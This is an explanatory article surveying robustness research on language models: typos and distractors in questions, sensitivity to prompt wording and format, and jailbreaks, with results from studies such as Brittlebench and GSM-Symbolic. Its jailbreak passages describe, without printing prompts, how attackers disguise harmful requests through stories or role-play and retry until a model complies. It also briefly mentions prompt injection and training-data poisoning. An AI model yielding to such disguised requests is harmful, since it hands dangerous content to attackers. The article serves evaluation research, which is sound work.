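# Robustness research on language models: altered questions, instruction wording and jailbreak attacks as separate lines of work

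## What robustness means for a language model, and how three lines of work formed

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model is robust if it keeps behaving as intended when its input changes in ways that should not alter that behaviour. For example, it should still give the right answer when a user misspells a word, and it should give the same facts whether the user asks curtly or politely. To test robustness, researchers deliberately change an input, which is called a perturbation, and compare the model's behaviour before and after.

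Research on the robustness of language models follows three largely separate lines. In one, researchers alter a question and check whether the model still answers correctly. In another, they keep the question the same and reword or reformat the instruction around it. The third, jailbreak research, borrows much of its vocabulary from computer security and studies inputs designed to make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers in all three lines use the word "robustness", but they use different test sets and report different scores.

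### One question, three tests

A prompt is the text that a person or a program sends to a language model. In a test it usually has two parts, an instruction and the data on which the model should carry it out. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes this as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the data. For example, the instruction might be "Answer in one word" and the data "What is the capital of Australia?" The question is the item. A prompt template is the fixed instruction and layout into which a tester inserts each item. A benchmark is a standard collection of items with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks present every item in a single standard wording, called the canonical prompt.

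An altered-question test might change the item to "What is the captial of Australia?" The correct answer is still Canberra, so a model that gave Canberra before and now gives Sydney has failed. The test is fair only if the typo is a meaning-preserving change, which needs checking because dropping two letters from "Australia" makes the question about Austria, and the right answer becomes Vienna. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving when it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information that the question needs. They had a language model check 100 altered items for every pairing of benchmark and type of change. For the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words, three expert annotators looked more closely at 35. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

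A test of instruction wording leaves the item unchanged and rewords the text around it. For example, "Answer in one word" becomes "Give a one-word reply to the question below", or the label "Question:" becomes "Q:". Zhu and colleagues point out that such a change can affect more answers than a typo in a single item, because a model that handles the new instruction badly may get every item that uses the template wrong.

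In a jailbreak attack, someone tries to get a model to produce something it refuses when asked plainly, such as working malicious software. The attacker disguises the request, for instance by setting it in a story or giving the model a role to play, and keeps sending new versions until one works. The right behaviour is to refuse every version. There is no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge whether each reply is harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's main difficulties, because human raters disagree about what is harmful and many replies fall somewhere between a clean refusal and a dangerous answer, such as a willing reply whose content is wrong.

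The behavior these tests examine comes from two stages of training. After its initial training, a model only continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it does what the prompt asks. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests, often using human ratings of its replies. In both stages the model learns from a finite set of phrasings, and what it learns is not guaranteed to apply to new ones. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) report that instruction-tuned models can lose substantial performance when test instructions are phrased differently from those in training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) repeats the finding in its review of the evidence.

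Such a mismatch is called distribution shift, which means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training data. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term "robustness", Freiesleben and Grote (2023) give the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times, and a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were less reliable signs. An unfamiliar instruction is a mild case of distribution shift, and a jailbreak is a shift that somebody causes deliberately.

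### Four questions for any test

A common first definition is that a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on European AI regulation, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) accept this as an intuition but show that it leaves open which changes count as small, which outputs matter and how stable they must be. They propose that any claim of robustness should specify "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to hold steady, and "robustness to what", the perturbations it has to withstand.

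Freiesleben and Grote define robustness in terms of a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (the range of changes considered) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In the Australian example, the target could be accuracy on a set of geography questions, the modifier their spelling, the domain one typo per question and the tolerance one percentage point. Changing any of the four can change whether a model counts as robust, so saying that a model "is robust" conveys little without specifying them.

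Their definition does not emphasize two practical matters on which the three lines differ most: the source of the perturbation and the way separate results are combined into one score. A typo may come from a random process, a paraphrase from a list that the tester drew up in advance, and a jailbreak from an opponent who reads the model's replies and adjusts. An average-case score describes performance under typical changes, while a worst-case score describes performance under the most damaging change that anyone found.

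The distinction between average and worst-case scores is older than chat assistants. In image recognition, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a test set of 75 ordinary corruptions, with each type at five levels of severity. It defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. Freiesleben and Grote's definition, read literally, sets a worst-case standard because it requires stability under *every* change in the domain. Many published robustness scores are averages and would not meet that standard.

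Worst-case scoring often goes with inputs written by an attacker, because an attacker looks for the worst case. But a tester can also write twenty harmless versions of an instruction and report the worst result among them.

Anyone designing a robustness test has to decide what changes, what must stay the same, who or what chooses the change, and how to combine the results into a score.

### Where the three lines came from

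The earliest work behind this research was in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change people could hardly see could make a network misclassify a picture. They computed the change by maximising the network's error, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as the result of small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. They attributed the weakness to networks responding to their inputs in a largely linear way. This explanation gave them a quick way to produce adversarial examples and train networks on them.

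*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the corruption study, reports that adversarial robustness had become so popular that people often used the term interchangeably with "robustness". Speech recognition researchers cared more about street noise, background chatter and wind, because those problems were common and unsolved. The split between research on attacks and research on everyday noise therefore predates today's language models, and research on their robustness has inherited it.

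An image can be altered imperceptibly by making a pixel slightly brighter, but any change to a word is visible, so researchers on language systems turned to edits that a reader would forgive. Between 2018 and 2020 they built tools that later work kept reusing. DeepWordBug and TextBugger introduce typos, TextFooler and BertAttack swap words for near-synonyms, and StressTest and CheckList can add irrelevant material. AdvGLUE, a set of altered items from 2021, applied adversarial edits to an established suite of language-understanding tasks. Today's altered-question tests developed from this work. At the time, most systems under test were classifiers trained for one task each, with no instruction to reword.

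That changed after 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a single model could take on a new task from a description and a few worked examples in its input, with no further training. The wording of the description could now cause errors. Zhu and colleagues applied seven of the older attack methods to the instruction and left the test items unchanged. They produced 4,788 altered prompts and tested them across 8 tasks and 13 datasets. They call these "adversarial prompts" but admit that this is a slight abuse of terminology, because the prompts were meant to imitate the slips and phrasings of ordinary users, so "adversarial" in this literature does not always imply an attacker.

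Jailbreaking began among users of ChatGPT, who started trading ways around its refusals soon after OpenAI released it to the public in November 2022. During 2023 researchers took up the subject and automated the search for such inputs, partly with methods derived from the work on images. Schwinn and colleagues, comparing the two fields in early 2025, found that image research had a clear objective (the right label), an agreed limit on how far an attacker could alter a picture, reliable attacks and mostly open models. They found none of these firmly established in jailbreak research, where threat models (statements of an attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources) varied from study to study.

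The lack of a limit on how much a jailbreak can change the text affects how robustness is defined. In image research, an attacker with no such limit could replace the picture with a different one, and the result would show nothing about the classifier. A jailbreaker can rewrite a request completely and still pose a real test, provided that the model produces the harmful content. The perturbation preserves the underlying request, but the new text may have nothing else in common with the original.

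The table sets out the usual practice in each line.

| | Altered questions | Instruction wording | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The item: spelling, word choice, added sentences | The prompt template: phrasing, layout, choice of examples | The harmful request or the text around it, often without limit |
| What must stay the same | The correct answer | The correct answer, and with it the benchmark score | The refusal |
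| Who or what chooses the change | A fixed rule, a paraphrasing program or a search for damaging edits | The tester, from a set of plausible wordings | An attacker, human or automated, who can often see the replies |
| How the results combine | Average over items | Average over items for each template, then a comparison of templates | Success if any permitted try works, then the share of requests |
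| Usual metric | Fall in accuracy from original to altered items | Gap between the best and the worst template | Attack success rate |
| Research community | Natural language processing | Benchmark design and model evaluation | Machine-learning security and AI safety |

Some studies don't fit their column in every respect. TextFooler alters harmless items, but it searches for the edits that do the most damage to a particular model, so it tests the worst case, as jailbreaking does. *PromptRobust*, which belongs to the middle column, also tests the worst case.

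### Other ways of dividing the field

The field could also be divided in other ways. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness research in machine learning conceptually fragmented, mainly because researchers have different purposes. Attacks are a concern for a maker of self-driving cars, for example, but not for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They also mention briefly that conferences reward narrow, well-posed problems over general theory. Attempts to map the work on language models have drawn the boundaries in quite different places, depending on which of the four questions came first.

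In *Towards Building a Robust Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Model*, Hong, Shao and colleagues (2024) classify robustness research by what is perturbed. "Prompt robustness" concerns instructions, with *PromptRobust* (under its earlier name, PromptBench) as the example, and "task robustness" concerns task data, with AdvGLUE as one of several examples. This division exactly matches the one between research on instruction wording and research on altered questions. The classification does not include jailbreaks. The closest attack it covers is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model processes, and it is listed under prompt robustness.

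By that criterion, jailbreaks might belong there too. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) divide a query into a task description, optional worked examples and a question. In their jailbreak tests the question stays clean and only the description varies, so a jailbreak is structurally a change of instruction. However, they classify attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be misclassification, jailbreak or hallucination (a fluent but false answer). This puts altered questions and altered instructions together under misclassification, where they are tested in every combination. There are four combinations of clean and altered parts without worked examples, and eight with them.

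*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides robustness into adversarial robustness, which covers manipulated prompts, and out-of-distribution robustness, which covers unfamiliar situations, including a model's ability to recognise that a question lies beyond its knowledge. All three lines of work fall under adversarial robustness. Its "general noise" subheading includes spelling mistakes and FormatSpread, a method that tries out a range of plausible prompt formats. Its "toxic" prompts subheading includes jailbreaks and also MathAttack, which alters mathematical word problems while preserving their logic, although these problems contain nothing toxic. The scheme thus splits altered questions between two subheadings, according to whether a method was presented as an attack. The adversarial category also includes very long inputs and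 the procedures by which a model selects its next word, which makes the label too broad to explain much.

Kumar and Mishra have seven dimensions:

- resilience to adversarial attacks
- generalisation to data unlike the training data
- sensitivity to prompt variations
- handling of noisy or corrupted input
- consistency and reliability of outputs
- fairness under stress
- robustness specific to a task, such as logical reasoning or writing code

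Jailbreaks belong to the adversarial dimension and instruction wording to prompt variations, but altered questions fall under several dimensions. A typo counts as noise if a user makes it by accident and as an attack if someone inserts it deliberately, though the model receives the same characters either way. A model that changes its answer when a question is reworded has a consistency problem under this scheme, and arguably a prompt-variation problem as well. Kumar and Mishra acknowledge that their dimensions overlap. This happens because some dimensions are defined by the source of a change, some by its location and some by the quality that should be preserved.

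More recent measuring tools still group these lines of work differently. Romanou and colleagues put changes to questions and templates into one scheme, with a single measure for both. Their comparison of eleven earlier works has columns for changes at the level of words, prompts, instructions, paraphrases and specific tasks, but none for attacks on refusals. The evaluation platform in *aiXamine* (2026) instead runs separate services for adversarial robustness (scored on AdvGLUE and a successor), jailbreak robustness and out-of-distribution robustness. Altered questions and jailbreaks therefore have their own services, but instruction wording does not.

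Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to high-risk systems, covers accidental problems and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) summarizes paragraph 4 as requiring resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", and paragraph 5 as requiring cybersecurity measures against adversarial attacks and against poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. A user's typo would fall under paragraph 4 and a jailbreak most naturally under paragraph 5. An instruction that a company's own staff accidentally worded badly is presumably a fault, though the Act does not mention this case. Tamponi and colleagues observe that the Act sets no metrics or thresholds for robustness and leaves both to technical standards.

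## Accuracy when the question itself is altered

To test a model on altered questions, researchers take questions with known answers, alter them, check that each answer still holds, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. If a model gets 80% of the original questions right and 74% of the altered ones, its accuracy drops by six percentage points.

The drop in accuracy is a net figure, because an alteration can make a correct answer wrong but can also, by luck, make a wrong answer correct, and the two effects cancel out. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library of 68 text alterations. In an example using school science questions, swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", barely changed the accuracy of any model compared, yet it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

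### Which changes should alter the answer

Testers intend most alterations to leave the correct answer unchanged. Typos test whether a model can recognize misspelled words, and paraphrases test whether it depends on one particular wording. Adding an irrelevant sentence tests whether the model can tell which information matters. Reordering multiple-choice options shows whether it favors a particular position or letter, such as A.

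Other alterations should change the answer. New numbers in an arithmetic problem require a new calculation, so recalling the old result doesn't help. The method stays the same, so the model's accuracy over the whole set should too. A contrast set pairs an item with a near-copy in which a small edit changes the correct answer. For example, a model that answers "Mercury" to both "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Which planet is farthest from the Sun?" has missed the edit.

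Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, called these two weaknesses oversensitivity and overstability. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, like the image classifiers that imperceptible noise could fool. An overstable model treats sentences with different meanings as equivalent because they share many words. Fixing one weakness can worsen the other, since a model that learned to ignore every small difference would handle typos well but fail the contrast set.

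### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang built their test on SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer appears word for word in the paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of the paragraph and left everything else unchanged. A program created the sentence by first altering a copy of the question, replacing some words with opposites and names with similar names. It turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution. It then picked a false answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", and combined the two into a statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.

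Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and wrote up to five versions of each sentence, and other crowdworkers removed any that contradicted the true answer. The attack then kept the version that made the system's answer least accurate. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how much the words of the given answer overlap with those of the correct one. When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

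On the same test, human readers fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from keeping only the worst response across up to five versions, which counts the occasional slips that even careful readers make. When Jia and Liang instead added a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, a loss of about three points. The sixteen systems still fell to an average of about 47, a loss of nearly 29 points.

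They also retrained one system on paragraphs with distractors, which raised its score on the original attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. These systems were much smaller than today's language models and could do only this one task, but the result shows that a system can pass an altered-question test without acquiring the ability the test was meant to measure.

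### New numbers in school mathematics

GSM8K is a popular set of school math word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by marking the names and numbers as variables. Each template included conditions that kept the problem sensible, such as requiring a quantity to divide evenly. They generated 50 versions of each template, producing 50 test sets of 100 questions each. They checked ten random samples from each template by hand and, after the tests, reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

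Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied between the 50 sets, and that Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. They took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, and said that nobody would expect it from a pupil who understood the mathematics. But Gemma2-9B's spread is roughly what one would expect from any solver who gets a fifth of the questions wrong. If a model had an independent 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about four points, and Gemma2-9B's was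 three.

The fall in the average is also disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it statistically significant for nearly all the models. Critics objected that their test does not account for the uncertainty in the score on the original 100 questions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the results are not significant under the critics' test. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on the new versions but scored 95.4% on a harder set with an extra relevant clause in each problem, so the first fall was probably noise.

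Accuracy fell much further when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80.7% to 18.0%. Adding eight worked solutions of the same problem to the prompt, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement, made little difference to most of the models tested this way, though a few weaker ones improved markedly.

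### Models that reason before answering

o1-preview was an early reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such working might give a model the chance to notice a typo or to discard an irrelevant fact.

Older models got only part of this benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to show its working. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) altered questions from six arithmetic test sets. The model answered the original questions with 84.3% accuracy. Scrambling characters lowered this to 77.5%, replacing words with others that sound alike lowered it to 72.2%, and adding irrelevant conditions lowered it to 58.9%. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy to 80.2% with scrambled characters and 79.0% with sound-alike words, but didn't help with irrelevant conditions, where accuracy was 58.4%. A language model wrote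 the alterations, so some may have changed the correct answer by mistake.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests more recent models on nested sentences like the one in its title, keeping the grammar fixed and varying whether the content is plausible. A model that guesses from what usually happens, without following the grammar, should do worse on the implausible sentences. At the sixth level of complexity, Anthropic's Claude without extended thinking correctly answered 18.0% of the hard questions about plausible sentences and 15.6% of those about implausible ones. With thinking switched on, it reached 58.8% and 60.8%. On the easy questions, thinking raised its accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones, so it relied less on plausibility. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, gaining more on plausible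 sentences.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, analyze mathematically how much extra reasoning steps can help when a question is altered. They model reasoning as a series of steps, each of which uses the previous step's result and rereads the question. A step passes on at most a fraction γ of the disturbance it receives, and rereading the altered question adds at most C times the size of the alteration. If γ is below 1, old disturbances fade, but each rereading adds a new one. After many steps, the upper limit on the total disturbance therefore settles at C/(1 − γ) times the size of the alteration, rather than falling to zero.

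This is an upper bound, so it allows for a lasting effect but doesn't prove that one occurs. Wang and colleagues also conclude that extra steps reduce the disturbance, but in their formula the bound falls with more steps only if the first step magnifies the alteration by more than C/(1 − γ). Their experiments varied the instructions and kept the questions fixed, so they provide only indirect evidence about altered questions.

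### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2026. They applied fifteen perturbations of four kinds:

- word-level changes: typos, deleted function words, stray spaces, and words merged or split
- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
- added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrase: a rewording by GPT-4o, with new vocabulary, new grammar or no fixed rule

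The experiments used eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two, HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (grade-school math), require a free-form answer, and only two models were tested on them. The table gives results for five of the eight models on the multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. Each drop is in percentage points and is for the most damaging change of its kind.

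| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy. Claude's drop of 6.49 points came from runs of extra spaces between words, while typos lowered its accuracy by 4.28 points. GPT-5's drop of 9.32 points came from typos. The program gave each word a 50% chance of receiving a typo, so the typo results apply to very careless typing.

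Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy far less than word-level changes did, even though it changes more of the text. The difference is clear for Claude. When Romanou and colleagues estimated how much the results depended on the choice of benchmarks, the plausible range for its drop in accuracy was 4.2 to 10.1 points for word-level changes and 0 to 1.5 for paraphrase. GPT-5's ranges overlap heavily, at 4.1 to 17.2 and 0.7 to 12.4, so the evidence doesn't establish that paraphrase is easier for it. Romanou and colleagues also point out that a language model wrote the paraphrases. It may have put the questions into standard phrasing that is easy for other models, in which case human rewordings could lower accuracy more.

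Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in the study, had the largest drop, about 21 points, when quotation marks surrounded the text. This number probably overstates how badly the model understood the questions, because the scoring program counted only a letter placed inside a marked answer field. With worked examples in the prompt, the same padding lowered its accuracy to 10.67%, well below chance. A confused model that still chose an option each time would not score so low, so many replies probably had no answer in the required form.

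Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the damaged words into its code. A variable name with a space in the middle stops a program from running, even if the logic is right. HumanEval questions also include the opening lines of the program, so a stray space there arguably changes the task. On the math benchmark GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%.

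Romanou and colleagues also compared how six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) ranked before and after a single perturbation. The order changed in 63% of cases. The comparison did not include Claude or GPT-5. The figure counts any change of order, even a swap between two closely matched models, so it does not mean that rankings usually change a lot. The correlation between the rankings before and after was about 0.9 for spaces around punctuation and between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with line breaks or quotation marks.

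Combining perturbations lowered accuracy further. On MMLU, some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the two changes affected the result. Step-by-step reasoning helped little. For Claude, it reduced the average drop under three word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The study ran each condition only once, which matters most for the small differences and the changes of rank. A model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and a single run cannot separate that variation from the effect of the perturbation. The study's estimate of how much variation comes from surface form is therefore an upper limit. The models are also dated, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both came out in 2025 and have successors. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform with more.

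### "None of these"

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested twelve older open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. They added typos, doubled letters or removed letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as more words were altered. Microsoft's phi-4 dropped from 76.9% to 74.6%, 72.5% and 70.1% as typos increased. Doubled letters did less harm, and phi-4 still scored 74.5% when half the words had them. On GPQA, whose questions are much harder, the results showed no clear pattern.

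In Kodavali and Singh's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on the original questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 22% when the questions contained typos. Typos are unlikely to triple a model's accuracy, so a fault in the run on the original questions is a more plausible explanation than the resilience they attribute to the model.

They also altered the answer options. In one version they replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the correct answer. On MMLU, phi-4's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 33.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 68.0% to 14.8%.

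This is probably no longer the same question. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can pick it from a list without knowing anything about the other cities. If Canberra is missing, they have to reject every remaining option. When a question asks for the best or most likely answer, "None of these" may be incorrect, because one of the remaining options is now the best available. This alteration belongs with those that should change the answer, so a fall in accuracy is at most evidence of overstability.

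Much of the effect comes from how readily models choose the phrase itself. When "None of these" replaced a wrong option on MMLU, most scores rose slightly, as they would if models tended to avoid the phrase and so had one fewer option to choose from. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems with fewer options, many models favoured the phrase instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MuSR fell from 40.1% to 19.2% when the phrase was a wrong option and rose to 66.3% when it was the correct one. Neither change is strong evidence about whether the model understood the problems.

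### Changed answers and memorised questions

Studies differ in how well they check that an altered question keeps its answer. Kodavali and Singh compared the overall word frequencies of the original and altered questions and found no significant difference. This comparison cannot show that any particular question kept its answer, because deleting a single "not" can change the answer while barely affecting the frequencies.

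Romanou and colleagues checked directly whether the answers were still correct after the questions were altered, and nearly all were. In the few failures, the change affected words essential to the logic, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. But the judge and the human annotators saw the original beside the altered version, which makes a garbled word easy to recognise. Jia and Liang had people answer the altered questions without seeing the originals, so their study also shows how hard the alterations were for a human reader.

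Model judges can also be too lenient. Tran had a model compare texts before and after alteration, and it judged that a question beginning "What is the capital of France" had the same meaning as a version beginning "Why did the capital of France". It judged that word-level changes preserved the meaning 74% of the time, though this figure is based on only six source texts. Requiring the same meaning is also a stricter standard than that of Romanou and colleagues, who required only that the answer stay the same.

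The other rival explanation for the drop in accuracy is memorization. Benchmark questions circulate on the public web, often with their answers, and can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. An alteration that disrupts recall lowers the model's accuracy to what it would have been on unfamiliar questions, so the drop measures how much memorization had inflated the original score.

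New questions can separate the two explanations. If a model is relying on memorised answers, it should also do worse on new questions of the same difficulty, and altering those new questions should lower its accuracy little further. GSM-Symbolic allows both comparisons. The fall in accuracy from the original questions to the renumbered ones fits memorisation, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest. But the problems with irrelevant statements came from the same templates and also had new numbers, so recall of GSM8K answers cannot explain why GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on them than on the renumbered questions.

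Brittlebench has no such comparison, because all its questions come from established public benchmarks. One would help explain GPT-5's results. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by 0.19 points and GPT-5's by 3.68. Every word-level change and every paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, while padding, which leaves the question's wording intact, lowered it by less than one. Memorised wording could produce this pattern, but it would not explain why adding a persona or an emotional phrase, which also leaves the wording intact, lowered GPT-5's score by about four points in each case.

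Some newer tests generate their questions by program, which makes them harder to memorise. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests whether models can tell if any assignment of true and false satisfies a whole set of logical conditions. The generator controls the conditions that settle the answer separately from the irrelevant ones, so it can add distractions without changing the answer. Because a model can score well by saying "yes" most of the time, it must also supply an assignment that works, which a program checks. The test still doesn't isolate reasoning completely, since a model can also fail by running past the length limit and leaving no readable answer, as Phi4-reasoning-plus, one of the seven models tested, often did.

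*A2RBench* (2026) replaces the symbols in abstract puzzles with unfamiliar ones while keeping the underlying rule. It measures reliance on familiar symbols as accuracy on the original puzzles minus accuracy on the altered ones. The puzzles are difficult even for recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 30.6% of the full set and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 20.8%. When accuracy is this low, a small difference between the two versions is hard to interpret, because puzzles that a model cannot solve in either form add nothing to the difference.

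## Sensitivity to the wording and format of instructions

To measure prompt sensitivity, a tester runs the same items through several templates and gets an accuracy score for each. The tester can report the average, the standard deviation, or the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst templates. With several models, the tester can also rank them under each template and check whether the ranking changes. If one model scores 71% when the template ends in "Answer:" and 64% when it ends in "Your response:", while another scores 68% with both, then which model ranks higher depends on a detail that few people would think to report.

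### Layout and phrasing

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the layout of prompts. Its method, FormatSpread, treats a format as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A set of rules generates equivalent formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style while keeping the words of the labels the same.

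"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" measured how accuracy changes with prompt format on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly chosen formats and keeping the worked examples fixed. Across tasks and models, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Later papers usually quote the largest spread, which is about ten times the median.

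Tiny changes in format can cause large spreads in accuracy. In one task, which asks what kind of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. There was also little evidence that some formats are better across models. A format that beat another with LLaMA-2-7B also beat it with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Using the same template for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, another format reversed the result by at least two points in 14% of cases.

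Testing ten formats gives only a lower limit on the spread, and running hundreds of formats on every item is expensive. FormatSpread instead starts with a rough estimate of each format's accuracy, tests formats on small batches of items, and runs more tests on the promising ones. It uses half of its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points.

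In a larger study, *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions of established benchmarks and removed the faulty versions by hand, which left about 240 templates per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. In total, the study covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million runs, each using one item and one template. Most of these runs used 16 open models with at most 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

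To compare rankings they used Kendall's W, which treats each template as a judge that puts the models in order. With m templates and n models,

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i received and R̄ is the average of those sums. If every template gives the same order, the sums are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If the orders have nothing in common, the sums come out nearly equal and W is close to 0. On ten simple word exercises, such as finding a rhyme, W lay between 0.27 and 0.54. On fifteen harder reasoning tasks it lay between 0.63 and 0.87. In 15 of these 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues could find two templates whose rankings disagreed more than they agreed.

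Changing a single word also affected scores, in opposite directions for closely related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter" raised the score of Google's Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81% and lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. The published scores for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one item for each letter of the alphabet. With so few items, chance could easily move a score by ten points but is unlikely to move it by sixty.

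Models may do well on a benchmark's original prompt because it appeared in their training data. Consistent with this explanation, a smaller test of four OpenAI models found that they scored higher with the original wording than their estimated average across paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. But exposure during training cannot fully explain the sensitivity to wording. For a third benchmark, Mizrahi and colleagues used paraphrases that people had written after the models were trained, and the model rankings were again unstable on many tasks.

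### Searching for damaging instructions

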